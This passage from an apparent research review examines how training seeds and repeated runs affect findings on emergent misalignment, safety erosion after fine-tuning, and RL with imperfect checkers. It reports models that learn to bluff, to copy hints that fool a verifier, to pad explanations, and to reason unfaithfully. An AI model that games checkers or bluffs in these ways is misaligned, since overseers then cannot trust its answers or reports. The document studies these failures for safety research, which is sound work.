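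In GPT-4o, fine-tuning on insecure code damaged honesty more than general alignment. The model's accuracy on a deception test was 27% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 50% after secure code. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, it scored 64% after insecure code and 83% after secure code. Both versions still refused about 98 or 99% of harmful requests, so a developer who checked only refusals would have noticed almost no difference. Schreiber and Goldstein do not report how many GPT-4o runs produced these figures.

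The open models gave more mixed results. The table shows the gap between the secure-code and insecure-code scores for the five models that became misaligned on at least one seed and one that did not. A positive gap means the insecure code did more harm. The last two columns give the latest checkpoint at which the two versions did not yet differ significantly.

| Model | Gap, seed 100 | Gap, seed 200 | Last clean step, seed 100 | Last clean step, seed 200 |
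|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) | 24 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) | – | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) | – | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) | – | 32 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | – | – |

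Two models were misaligned on both seeds and three on only one. The paper's text counts six unaffected models, which showed no significant misalignment on either seed, but its summary table groups seven together. An appendix shows that the seventh, Llama-3.1-8B, had no significant misalignment on seed 100 and has no result for seed 200. It could not have been counted as misaligned on both seeds, so 2 in 11 is a fairer figure than the headline 2 in 12.

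Much of the seed's apparent effect in the three split results comes from the cut-off. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed it on seed 100. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9 points. Its two gaps differ by 0.95 points with a standard error of about 1.4, so the difference is well within the noise of the test. If the other two split models have similar standard errors on both seeds, their differences aren't clear either.

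Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the paper counts as unaffected, shows a stronger sign of a seed effect. Its two gaps differ by about 2.8 standard errors and have opposite signs. On seed 200, the model behaved slightly better after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code. But with 11 models, one difference of this size could be due to chance.

All three split models failed on seed 200, and both consistently misaligned models also had their wider gap on that seed. If the seed fixed the order of the training examples, one unlucky order may have affected several models at once, which would make their results less independent than they look. The pattern could also be due to chance, since all five models would have their wider gap on the same seed one time in 16.

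### Different timing, different kinds of failure

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment results from overtraining and that stopping early prevents it. On average, the misaligned runs had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by their last clean checkpoint, but the timing varied between seeds. Qwen3-235B was still clean at step 24 on seed 100, but on seed 200 its last clean checkpoint was step 12, when it had learned only 75% of the task. A developer who found step 24 safe in the first run and stopped the second run at the same step would have stopped too late. In the three models whose seeds disagreed, misalignment appeared only after step 28, 32 or 36, so the seed-100 runs might also have become misaligned with a little more training. Whether two seeds appear to agree can therefore depend on when the runs are scored.

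Truthfulness and general alignment did not always decline together. TruthfulQA scores fell significantly in 13 runs, while 7 runs failed the main test, and only 5 runs failed both. Four models lost truthfulness on both seeds and five on only one. Qwen3-235B, which was misaligned on both seeds in the main test, lost truthfulness on only one.

The seed also affected whether early stopping could have protected truthfulness. On seed 200, Llama-3.1-70B had learned 93% of the coding task before its truthfulness declined. On seed 100, its truthfulness declined before it had made any measurable progress on the task. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base learned the whole task first on seed 100 but lost truthfulness almost immediately on seed 200. Schreiber and Goldstein call the two patterns "solve-then-generalize" and "generalize-first" and ask what determines which one a model shows. Each model was trained on the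 same data with both seeds, so differences between runs must be part of the explanation.

They also suggest that some models may be inherently vulnerable, because 10 of the 12 showed the same truthfulness result after training on code as after training on reckless medical advice. But that comparison lists GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-Instruct as unaffected by code, even though both lost truthfulness on seed 100. Its code results match only the seed-200 runs, and several would have been different with seed 100. The effect of the medical data is clearer, since all 12 models became misaligned on the main test after training on it, as expected if reckless advice pushes models directly towards the behavior the test measures.

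Model size also seems to matter. Both consistently misaligned models have more than 200 billion parameters, and across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, the gap tended to grow with size (correlation 0.67). Schreiber and Goldstein say that one or two of the largest models may account for most of this correlation.

### What two seeds can establish

Suppose a recipe produces a model that fails 30% of the time it is run. Two runs will both pass 49% of the time, split 42% of the time and both fail 9% of the time. A developer who sees two passes has therefore learned little about safety, and one who sees two failures can't conclude that most runs fail. A split is more informative if the difference is too large to be test noise, because it shows that the recipe alone doesn't determine the result.

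The same arithmetic casts doubt on sorting models into "consistent", "inconsistent" and "unaffected". Among the 11 models with two seeds, 7 of 22 runs were misaligned, or 32%. If each run had a 32% chance of being misaligned regardless of model, chance alone would produce about one model with two misaligned runs, five with one and five with none. The actual counts were two, three and six, which is weak evidence that the models differ at all. The gap sizes are better evidence, since DeepSeek-V3.1 had by far the widest gap on both seeds.

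Two runs give an even less precise estimate of how much results vary. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three runs gave a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. That interval assumes that run scores follow a bell curve. Under the same assumption, the interval for two runs is about 0.45 to 32 times the estimated standard deviation. If the scores form two clusters, even this interval may be too narrow, because both runs can easily fall in the same cluster.

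### Five runs on harmless data

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards when the data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied how much this effect depends on chance. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and Alpaca, two collections of ordinary questions and answers. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds, and each run went through its data five times. They then gave every model 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled.

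The team measured variation from testing and variation from training separately. To measure the first, they gave the same model the test five times, sampling its answers at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature sets how random a model's choice of words is). Scores usually varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned model refused a request for insults aimed at Asian students in one test and wrote racist abuse in another. To measure variation from training, the team compared models trained with the five seeds at a temperature of 0, where any difference in the answers comes from the training.

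Fine-tuning the open models substantially raised the rate of harmful answers in every combination, but by different amounts. The Llama model trained on Dolly fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. This gap reflects randomness in sampling answers as well as in training, and it is the widest of many, so it isn't typical. It still matters when comparing two safety methods that differ by a few points. For instance, higher temperatures made the Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with one run could have concluded the opposite.

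Fine-tuning on Alpaca had the opposite effect on GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model. It made the model less harmful on average, though the results again varied widely across five seeds. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applies its own safeguards during or after fine-tuning.

These scores measure willingness to help with harmful requests rather than honesty, since a model can answer a dangerous question truthfully. Their ranges therefore can't be used to estimate how much an honesty rate would vary. Fraser and colleagues draw a more general lesson for researchers with a fixed budget, asking reviewers to weigh single runs of five models against a more reliable estimate from five runs of one model.

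### Seeds in more recent studies

Papers in 2026 still differed in how they reported variation between seeds. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives standard deviations over five seeds for attempts to reverse emergent misalignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) uses three seeds but reports only the mean, so a reader can't tell whether one run differed from the other two. Nadaf found that a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time over three seeds, with a 95% confidence interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. But Nadaf's statistics treat the test question as the basic unit, so the interval mainly reflects the choice of questions.

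In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets with one seed each and tested them for eight kinds of misbehavior. They acknowledge that their intervals leave out variation between runs. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, using the same seed, and argue that training randomness therefore can't explain the difference. This claim is too strong because the effect of the bad answers may itself depend on the seed, and one pair of runs cannot show by how much. Their finding that deception rose consistently across models is more reliable because it doesn't depend on any single run.

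Small changes to the data may matter as much as the seed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment and its apparent cure were both highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples.

Dubiński and colleagues used extra seeds where a result looked suspicious. They mixed insecure code with harmless conversations in varying proportions and trained three models per mixture. On some questions, misaligned answers became rarer as the share of insecure code rose, which could easily have been noise. They therefore trained six models for each of three mixtures, and the confidence intervals for the high and low points did not overlap.

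In the same experiments, many of the models behaved well on the standard questions under every mixture, but gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the insecure-code training. A developer who used only the standard questions could have repeated the run with many more seeds and still found no misalignment.

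## Repeated reinforcement learning runs under an imperfect checker

Oversight training can produce dishonest models if it rewards claims that the checker cannot confirm. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small language models with a reward that they could adjust to favour dishonesty more or less strongly, and repeated several runs with new seeds. The seed determined how a run ended only when honest and dishonest answers earned almost the same reward.

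### A reward that pays for bluffs

Suppose a model has to say whether a short program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm this by running the program. The answer "correct" can't be confirmed in this way, because passing tests doesn't prove that a program has no faults. In one example, a function that should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression multiplies the step by n − 2 instead of n − 1. With a first term of 1, a step of 2 and n = 5, it returns 7 instead of 9, so this input is a valid counterexample.

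A model rewarded for answering "correct" whenever the tests find no fault also gets that reward on buggy programs whose bugs the tests miss. On those programs, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. Answering "buggy" with a counterexample is an honest attempt, which earns r if the checker accepts the counterexample and nothing otherwise. If a share p of the model's counterexamples are valid, an attempt earns pr on average.

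Bottman and Oblomkov used logic puzzles instead of programs in most of the runs, because they could generate as many puzzles as they needed and check every answer exactly. Each puzzle lists some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. A model that answers "derivable" can add a proof. A model that answers "underivable" has to list everything that does follow, so that the checker can confirm that the goal is missing. The reward was 1 for a valid proof, b = 0.6 for "derivable" without a valid proof, r for a valid list, and 0 for an invalid list. The checker could have rejected the unproved claims, but the researchers rewarded them to imitate the programming task, where an answer of "correct" can't be checked.

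The honesty rate was the share of 400 new underivable puzzles that the model called underivable, whether or not its list was valid. A run survived if its final rate was at least 60%, collapsed if it was at most 20%, and was undecided in between. The main set of runs started from a 3-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write proofs and lists. Before reinforcement learning, this model was 99% honest on puzzles whose proofs are two levels deep, and 77% of its lists were valid, so p = 0.77.

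### Comparing pr with b

The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of answers to each question. It assigns each answer an advantage, which in these experiments was the answer's reward minus the group's average. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose a group of n answers to an underivable puzzle contains k bluffs and n − k attempts. The expected average reward is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. Subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of answer gives:

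expected advantage of a bluff = (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

expected advantage of an attempt = k/n × (pr − b)

In any group with both bluffs and attempts, training favours bluffs if b is larger than pr and attempts if pr is larger. Suppose a group of eight has two bluffs and six attempts. If r = 0.62, an attempt earns about 0.48 on average and the group averages 0.51. Bluffs then earn 0.09 more than the group average and attempts 0.03 less, so training makes bluffs more likely. If r = 0.97, an attempt earns about 0.75 and the group averages 0.71. Bluffs then earn 0.11 less than the group average and attempts 0.04 more, so training makes attempts more likely.

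When all eight answers in a group are bluffs, they have no effect on training, because each earns exactly the group's average reward. A model that has stopped making attempts therefore can't learn from the reward to make them again.

The simplest prediction is therefore that honesty survives when pr/b is above 1 and collapses when it is below 1, with p measured before training. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on puzzles of two depths, programs and school mathematics, and honesty did not collapse in any run with a ratio above 1. The exceptions to the prediction were runs with ratios slightly below 1 in which honesty survived.

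### Temporary dips in honesty

The comparison of pr with b ignores the puzzles on which "derivable" is the right answer. Training on those puzzles makes "derivable" more likely, and the effect spreads to underivable puzzles because the same weights produce both verdicts. With this effect included, a training step should make the model more honest when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c)/(W_t × b).

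The rate p̃ is the model's success rate with each underivable puzzle weighted by how undecided the model is about it. If the model answers "underivable" with probability h, the weight is h(1 − h), which is 0.25 when the model is equally likely to give either verdict and close to 0 when it nearly always gives the same one. This weighting is needed because a group affects the verdict only if it contains both verdicts. W_t is the sum of these weights over the underivable puzzles, and W_o is the sum over the derivable ones. The term c is the average reward a model loses by calling a derivable puzzle underivable, which was about 1 here.

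The last term, s, measures how strongly an update on derivable puzzles changes the verdict on underivable ones, compared with an update on other underivable puzzles. A value of 0 means no carry-over and 1 means full carry-over. The researchers estimated s at 1.03 from the directions in which the two kinds of puzzle change the model's weights. At the start of training W_o was 1.57 times W_t, so κ was about 1.03 × 1.57/0.6, or 2.7. Honesty should therefore fall at first in any run whose ratio is below about 3.7, even if honest attempts earn considerably more reward than bluffs.

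This pull soon fades. Within 13 to 18 steps, the model answered almost every derivable puzzle the same way each time, so W_o shrank and κ fell close to 0. The outcome then depended mainly on how pr compared with b. Runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 dropped from 99% honest to between 84% and 94% at their first tests, then climbed back to between 94% and 98%. The recovery came some steps after the condition began to favour honesty, partly because the optimizer, Adam, moves the weights along a running average of recent updates.

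The two programming models dipped much further. At a ratio of 1.25, one fell from recognizing 66% of buggy programs to 0%, and had recovered only to 39% when training ended at step 100. The other fell from 65% to 7% and reached 49% by step 200. When the researchers left correct programs out of the training data, the first model showed no dip, as the condition predicts, but it ended up calling every correct program buggy. Anyone who tested the two original runs at their lowest points would have concluded that the recipe destroys honesty.

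### Seeds just below the threshold

The table shows the honesty rate, in percent, for ten runs on the two-level puzzles. The seed changed the order of the training puzzles, and every run sampled its own answers.

| pr/b | Seed | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 | Step 100 | Step 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 85 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.80 | 2 | 81 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
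| 0.93 | 1 | 89 | 40 | 44 | 59 | 76 | – |
| 0.93 | 2 | 91 | 67 | 35 | 7 | 35 | – |
| 0.95 | 1 | 88 | 47 | 30 | 43 | 82 | 85 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 89 | 61 | 42 | 6 | 38 | 68 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 90 | 54 | 48 | 71 | 62 | 78 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 88 | 58 | 39 | 72 | 69 | 83 |
| 1.07 | 1 | 89 | 84 | 90 | 96 | 94 | – |
| 1.07 | 2 | 93 | 94 | 96 | 97 | 96 | – |

Neither seed survived at 0.80. One of two survived at 0.93, all four at 0.95 and both at 1.07. The researchers also repeated seed 1 at 0.80 on a different type of processor. The honesty rate at step 20 was 89% instead of 85%, but the run still collapsed.

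The difference between 0.93 and 0.95 is less clear than it looks from the counts, because the runs at 0.95 went on for 60 more steps. At step 100, only three of those four were above 60%. The fourth, seed 2, had fallen to 6% and recovered to 38%. The undecided run at 0.93 had followed a similar path, falling to 7% and recovering to 35%. Seed 2 was at 81% by step 120, so the undecided run might also have survived if it had continued. Seed 4 at 0.95 recovered unevenly, sinking to 42% at step 140 before finishing at 83%. Sampling error on 400 puzzles is at most about 2.5 points, too small to explain these swings.

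Early results did not show which run would do better. The two runs at 0.93 matched in honesty and in the validity of their lists through step 30. Honesty then fell faster in the run that eventually did better, and at step 40 it was 40% honest while the other was 67% honest. A developer who could finish only one run and chose at step 40 would have kept the one whose outcome was still unclear at step 100.

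The collapsed models still held the information they needed to answer correctly. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to tell derivable from underivable puzzles. When they applied the same probe to ten collapsed models and gave it one puzzle of each kind, it still ranked the two correctly 92% to 99% of the time. This supports calling the false answers bluffs rather than mistakes, although a probe can show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

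### Paying at random

If p had stayed at 0.77, every run below a ratio of 1 should have collapsed. But the checker rewards valid lists, so the model gets better at writing them. In the runs at a ratio of 0.95, p rose to between 0.86 and 0.87 by step 160. At that ratio, attempts earn more reward than bluffs once p passes b/r, or about 0.81. Whether a run stays honest therefore depends on whether attempts improve before bluffs crowd them out. At a ratio of 0.80, p would have to pass 0.97, and even a run at a ratio of 3 only raised it to about 0.87 in 100 steps.

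To test this explanation, the researchers ran a control that rewarded "underivable" at random. It gave the reward r with probability 0.77 without checking the list, so the expected reward matched the checker's at the start, but better lists brought no extra reward. At 0.95, all four seeds fell to 1% honest or less. The single random-reward runs at 0.80 and 0.93 also collapsed, while the one at 1.07 survived at 87%. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, including three on harder puzzles, five runs with the checker survived and none with random rewards did, a difference unlikely to be luck.

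To check whether valid lists had become more common because the models had stopped attempting hard puzzles, the researchers compared each attempt with the original model's success rate on the same puzzle. By the end of the runs at 0.95, attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than the original model's. About 11 of those points came from improvement and about 1 from a shift towards easier puzzles.

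### A forecast of the odds

Bottman and Oblomkov also estimated how often a run wins the race by simulating the full condition step by step. They assumed that the checker raises p faster when the model makes more attempts, up to a limit. The only randomness was in which puzzles and answers each batch contained. They fitted the simulation's three constants to runs outside the narrow band where the race is close, and tried two versions of how the optimizer updates the weights.

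For the two-level puzzles, the simulation gave no chance of survival at 0.80, a 15% to 59% chance at 0.93 after 100 steps, and near certainty at 0.95 after 160 steps. The observed outcomes agree with these estimates, although one survivor in two runs would fit almost any probability.

A stronger test used harder puzzles, with proofs three levels deep, on which p started at 0.66. The researchers trained three seeds with the checker and three with random rewards. Before the runs had finished, they recorded a forecast that, at a ratio of 0.92, each run with the checker would have a 4% to 13% chance of surviving 160 steps and every random-reward run would collapse. None of the runs with the checker survived. They ended at 20%, 47% and 36% honest, and the random-reward runs ended at 0.2% or less.

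The forecast of no survivors was correct but fairly safe. At those odds, all three runs would fail to survive between 66% and 88% of the time, and the simple rule that runs below a ratio of 1 collapse also predicts no survivors. The simulation made a more distinctive prediction that runs with the checker would stay more honest than runs rewarded at random, and every one of them did from step 60 onwards. It predicted the path less accurately, as all three runs with the checker had fallen to between 4% and 15% by step 40, lower than one version of the simulation predicted in nine cases out of ten, and then partly recovered. The only source of chance in the simulation is the batches, so real runs probably vary more than it suggests.

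### When chance matters

On the two-level puzzles, the outcome of a run varied by chance only at ratios between about 0.92 and 0.95. Well below that band every run collapsed, and above 1 every run survived. The mathematics runs followed the same pattern. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If p is the probability of a right answer, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p is greater than (1 − p)λ, which for this model meant a λ below 2.34. With λ at a quarter of that threshold, both seeds kept answering nearly every question. At four times the threshold, both answered "I don't know" at least 99% of the time, including on every problem the original model had solved in all eight attempts.

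A small change to the recipe, such as raising r by about 2% from 0.93 to 0.95, can therefore change the failure probability a great deal. If runs of one recipe with different seeds differ in honesty, the recipe may be close to such a threshold, and adjusting the reward may help more than picking the best seed. Two or three runs with the same result don't rule out a nearby threshold. A developer who can measure p before training can estimate where the recipe is relative to the threshold. But this requires a checker that judges certificates reliably, and a language model used as the judge may not do so.

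Increasing the reward for the honest answer works only up to a point. After training at a ratio of 3, the two programming models recognized 93% and 87% of buggy programs. However, they also called about half of the correct programs buggy, because the push towards "buggy" had spread to those programs too. Before training, they had judged 80% and 74% of correct programs correctly. The researchers had estimated from the measured carry-over that this problem would start at a ratio of about 2.2, and at a ratio of 2 neither model finished noticeably worse on correct programs. An honesty score that covered only buggy programs would have made the more harmful reward look better.

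A safer approach may be to start with a high reward and lower it later. In the first phase, p rises and the pull from the other puzzles fades. The reward can then drop to a level that would have put the original model at risk, as long as the improved model's p keeps the ratio above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov trained one model at a ratio of 3 for 100 steps, then cut the reward to the level that had given the original model a ratio of 0.95. The model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for another 100 steps. On the harder puzzles, they first trained a model by rewarding only valid certificates, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. They then used the reward level at which none of the three original runs had stayed honest. Three new seeds never fell below 67% honest and ended between 78% and 82%.

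The evidence for this schedule is thin. The two-level result comes from a single run, and the three seeds on harder puzzles all started from the same improved model, so they can't show whether repeating the generous phase would work as well. Those models also trained for longer in total than the models they were compared with.

The exact thresholds probably won't carry over to other recipes. The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps. Every programming run and most of the runs that mark the edges of the thresholds used a single seed. Bottman and Oblomkov also left out a step in standard GRPO, which divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. They calculate that this division would move the threshold on the two-level puzzles from a ratio of 1 to about 0.77, but they haven't tested it. The reward scheme was also artificial, since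 it rewarded bluffs by design and gave each question only two possible verdicts. Debate and prover–verifier training set up similar contests between honest and persuasive answers, but their payoffs are much harder to write down.

### Five seeds with the same result

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied a checker that can give wrong answers the same reward as right ones. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the answers.) A 0.5-billion-parameter model had to replace six digits according to a rule and write out the resulting 12 digits, but the checker tested only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so copying it always earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and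 answers that the checker would reject.

After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers on average, up from 69.5%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five seeds. Training favored dishonest answers even though the reward doesn't distinguish them from honest ones. One likely reason is that a model that tries to solve the problem sometimes gets the last two digits wrong, so copying is more dependable. In Bottman and Oblomkov's terms, b and r are equal and p is below 1, so the bluff has the higher expected reward.

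Moya and colleagues describe two pressures that can increase the share of wrong answers among those the checker accepts. Training reinforces accepted errors in proportion to how common they already are, so this pressure grows as they spread. An update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may also favour accepted errors even more, though it can instead work against them. In simulations with a simpler learner, the outcome depended on the initial share of errors among accepted answers: correctness kept improving at 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%. The language model's initial share was 56%.

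All five language-model runs began from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so their agreement shows only that the result holds across the randomness of reinforcement learning. A second checkpoint, fine-tuned on a different mixture, gave similar results, but neither checkpoint began with few accepted errors. The outcome reversed when the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and trained the model away from the errors they found. Correctness improved in all five seeds and averaged 95.2%, with about 72 checks per run.

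The team also proved that no one can tell from the training record alone whether the checker accepted wrong answers. If the checker accepts the same answers, the rewards and updates are identical whether or not some of those answers are wrong. Ten seeds with the same rising reward would therefore be no evidence of honesty unless someone also checked the answers independently.

### Effects that change size or sign

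A reward can do harm in every repeated run, but the amount of harm can vary between runs. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request. The flawed checker rewarded explanations that cited enough features to settle the decision, and it didn't penalize irrelevant features. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were responsible.

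The team could compute exactly how faithful each explanation was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two seeds trained with the flawed checker ended at 0.667 and 0.639, while two trained with an exact checker reached 0.838 and 0.905. In ten further comparisons using different software, the flawed checker always led to lower faithfulness, in seven cases by more than two standard errors. But the gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and the team could not find out why. Most of those comparisons changed the recipe as well as the seed, so they are better evidence of how far the result generalizes than of variation between seeds. They support the claim that this kind of checker does harm, but they don't establish how much.

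In Mendi and Bent (2026), *Why2Speak*, even the direction of an effect depended on the seed. A model with 8 billion parameters followed a group conversation, reasoned in writing, and decided whether to speak. The researchers tested whether the content of the reasoning affected the decision, because reasoning that doesn't would mislead anyone who relied on it for oversight. In one test they cut the reasoning off halfway, and in another they replaced it with neutral filler of the same length. If the content matters, the filler should change more decisions than the cut does. In the original model, the filler changed 40.3% of decisions and the cut 27.7%, a gap of 12.6 percentage points.

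They then trained the model with a reward for correct decisions, using three seeds, and the gaps were +4.6, −7.0 and +11.0 points. Each gap was statistically significant when tested on that model's own decisions, so a researcher with only the second seed could have reported, with apparently good evidence, that the retained reasoning had pulled decisions away from the model's original choices. The reward depended only on the decision, so it did not directly shape how the reasoning affected decisions.

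A second reward, which also gave the model credit when completing its reasoning changed the decision, produced gaps of +8.0, +11.0 and +6.3 points. Any of these would look like a large improvement over the first reward's second seed, but none would over its third. Mendi and Bent therefore compare rewards by run, not by test question. Counted that way, the first reward has three observations with a mean of about +3 points and a standard error of about 5, which isn't enough to tell whether its average effect is positive or negative.

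## Choosing what to vary between runs

Repeated runs are independent only in what differs between them. The five matching runs by Moya and colleagues, for example, shared everything up to reinforcement learning. Random variation can come from the pretraining seed, the starting weights of any part added for fine-tuning, the order of the data, the answers sampled during reinforcement learning, and the hardware. A developer who wants to know how often a training recipe fails has to decide which of these to vary. Varying the pretraining seed takes by far the most compute, and recent evidence suggests that it can also matter the most.

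### What a new pretraining seed costs

Sellam and colleagues estimated that each of their BERT pretraining runs used 1,728 hours on Google's TPU chips. Fine-tuning one pretrained model on every task, including five repeats of each and a search for good learning rates, used about 208 hours on graphics processors and 8 on TPUs. BERT is small by current standards. For a 7-billion-parameter model, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15,000 processor-hours per pretraining run.

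Ordinary test scores often vary too little between pretraining seeds to justify repeating pretraining. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three pretraining seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% on standard tasks. But on a test of grammar, the method under study lowered the score by 0.3 points with one seed and raised it by 0.9 with another. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports much larger swings in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and accuracy still varied substantially when only the initial weights changed.

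### 278 pretraining runs on a map of cities

Yang and Park compared pretraining and fine-tuning seeds directly in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. To make hundreds of runs feasible, they used a six-layer model and an artificial world of 5,175 cities, each with a fixed position on a flat map. The model was never given these positions and had to infer them from seven kinds of geometric statements, such as the distance between two named cities. Each of the 278 pretraining seeds set the initial weights and the order of the data.

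The researchers then fine-tuned every model on a new task, which was to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the training examples, all four cities came from the Americas or all four came from the rest of the world. The out-of-distribution test mixed the two groups and counted answers within 10 degrees as correct. Guessing scores about 6%. The researchers set the cut-off for real generalization at 20.5%, just above the best score among models whose pretraining data never related the two groups.

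The final pretraining losses (the models' prediction errors) all fell within a 5% band, but scores on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 62 of the 278 models passed the cut-off. The median score on new questions of the trained kind was 89%, so most of the others had still learned the task they were trained on. Picking the pretrained models with the lowest loss would hardly have helped, since two of the 27 lowest were among the 15 best generalizers, about as many as a random choice would give.

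Yang and Park tested how much the fine-tuning seed mattered by fine-tuning seven of the pretrained models with fourteen seeds each. The seed changed only the order of the examples. The table gives the scores on mixed questions, in percent.

| Pretrained model, by its original result | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best group | 33.6 | 39.2 | 44.6 |
| Good | 31.5 | 34.2 | 35.5 |
| Borderline | 16.9 | 22.8 | 34.7 |
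| Borderline | 13.9 | 23.1 | 30.8 |
| Borderline | 9.3 | 12.9 | 30.8 |
| Bad | 4.9 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| Bad | 6.6 | 8.4 | 9.8 |

The fine-tuning seed affected the pass/fail result only in the three borderline cases. Someone who had started from either of the bad models would have seen fourteen failures and might have concluded that the fine-tuning never works, but they would have seen fourteen successes if they had started from either of the top two.

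The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in this experiment, but that figure is too high for a typical case because the researchers chose the seven models to span the whole range. When they repeated the comparison with 43 randomly chosen pretrained models and ten fine-tuning seeds for each, the share fell to 73.6%. The standard deviation was 3.6 points between pretrained models and 2.1 points between fine-tuning runs of the same model.

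Yang and Park took ten seeds and pretrained 90 more models, each combining the initial weights of one seed with the data order of another. A seed's original score predicted neither how its weights did with other data orders nor how its data order did with other weights. They ran each combination once, so the results are only suggestive, but they don't support reusing the initial weights from a high-scoring seed in the next model.

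### Moving a representation between models

These comparisons show that the pretrained model matters, but not why. Yang and Park suspected that the cause was the model's representation of each city, the pattern of internal activity that stands for it. They first gave models the true coordinates of every city throughout pretraining and fine-tuning, which raised the average score on mixed questions from 17% to 90%. When they instead gave each city another city's coordinates, the score stayed at 17%, so the improvement came from the correct geometry.

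They then copied a representation from one of the best models, the teacher, into two bad ones. They trained each bad model on more ordinary pretraining text, with a penalty on the squared difference between its fifth-layer activity and the teacher's, and kept the penalty during fine-tuning. The two models' scores rose from below 10% to 28% and 27%. When the researchers instead trained the bad models to imitate the teacher's outputs, the models' predictions moved closer to the teacher's, but both still scored only 7% after fine-tuning.

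This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the representation and the outcome changed too. Two pretrained models can therefore give similar outputs and still respond differently to the same fine-tuning. If the same is true of honesty, questioning a pretrained model would not reliably reveal how honest it will be after oversight training. However, the transfer recovered only part of the possible gain, and Yang and Park could not say which property of a representation makes it good.

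The experiment was also limited because the models were tiny, their world was artificial, and the test measured a skill. Yang and Park repeated part of the work on Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, using the ten pretraining seeds per size that van der Wal and colleagues had released. They fine-tuned the models on facts about 400 invented people, including the city where each lived and the country each city was in. The training data stated the person's country outright for only 240 people, and they tested the models on the countries of the other 160.

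The ten smaller models scored between 21% and 32%, and the ten larger ones between 30% and 54%. Copying a representation from a stronger model raised the weakest small model from 22% to 40%. A control that held the model close to its own original representation reached 26%. In the larger models, copying into the deep layers beat the control in 22 of 24 settings. The transfer result therefore held in real language models, but the split between pretraining and fine-tuning seeds was not tested in the same way. The comparison of all ten models used only one fine-tuning seed for each pretrained Pythia model, so the ranges mix variation from both kinds of seed.

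### The same comparison in language models

In older work on BERT, the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds both had a substantial effect. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of their 25 pretrained models five times. On the HANS sentence pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, two models with the same pretraining seed disagreed on 11.7% of pairs, and two with different pretraining seeds disagreed on 18.1%. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore produced nearly two-thirds as much disagreement as changing both seeds.

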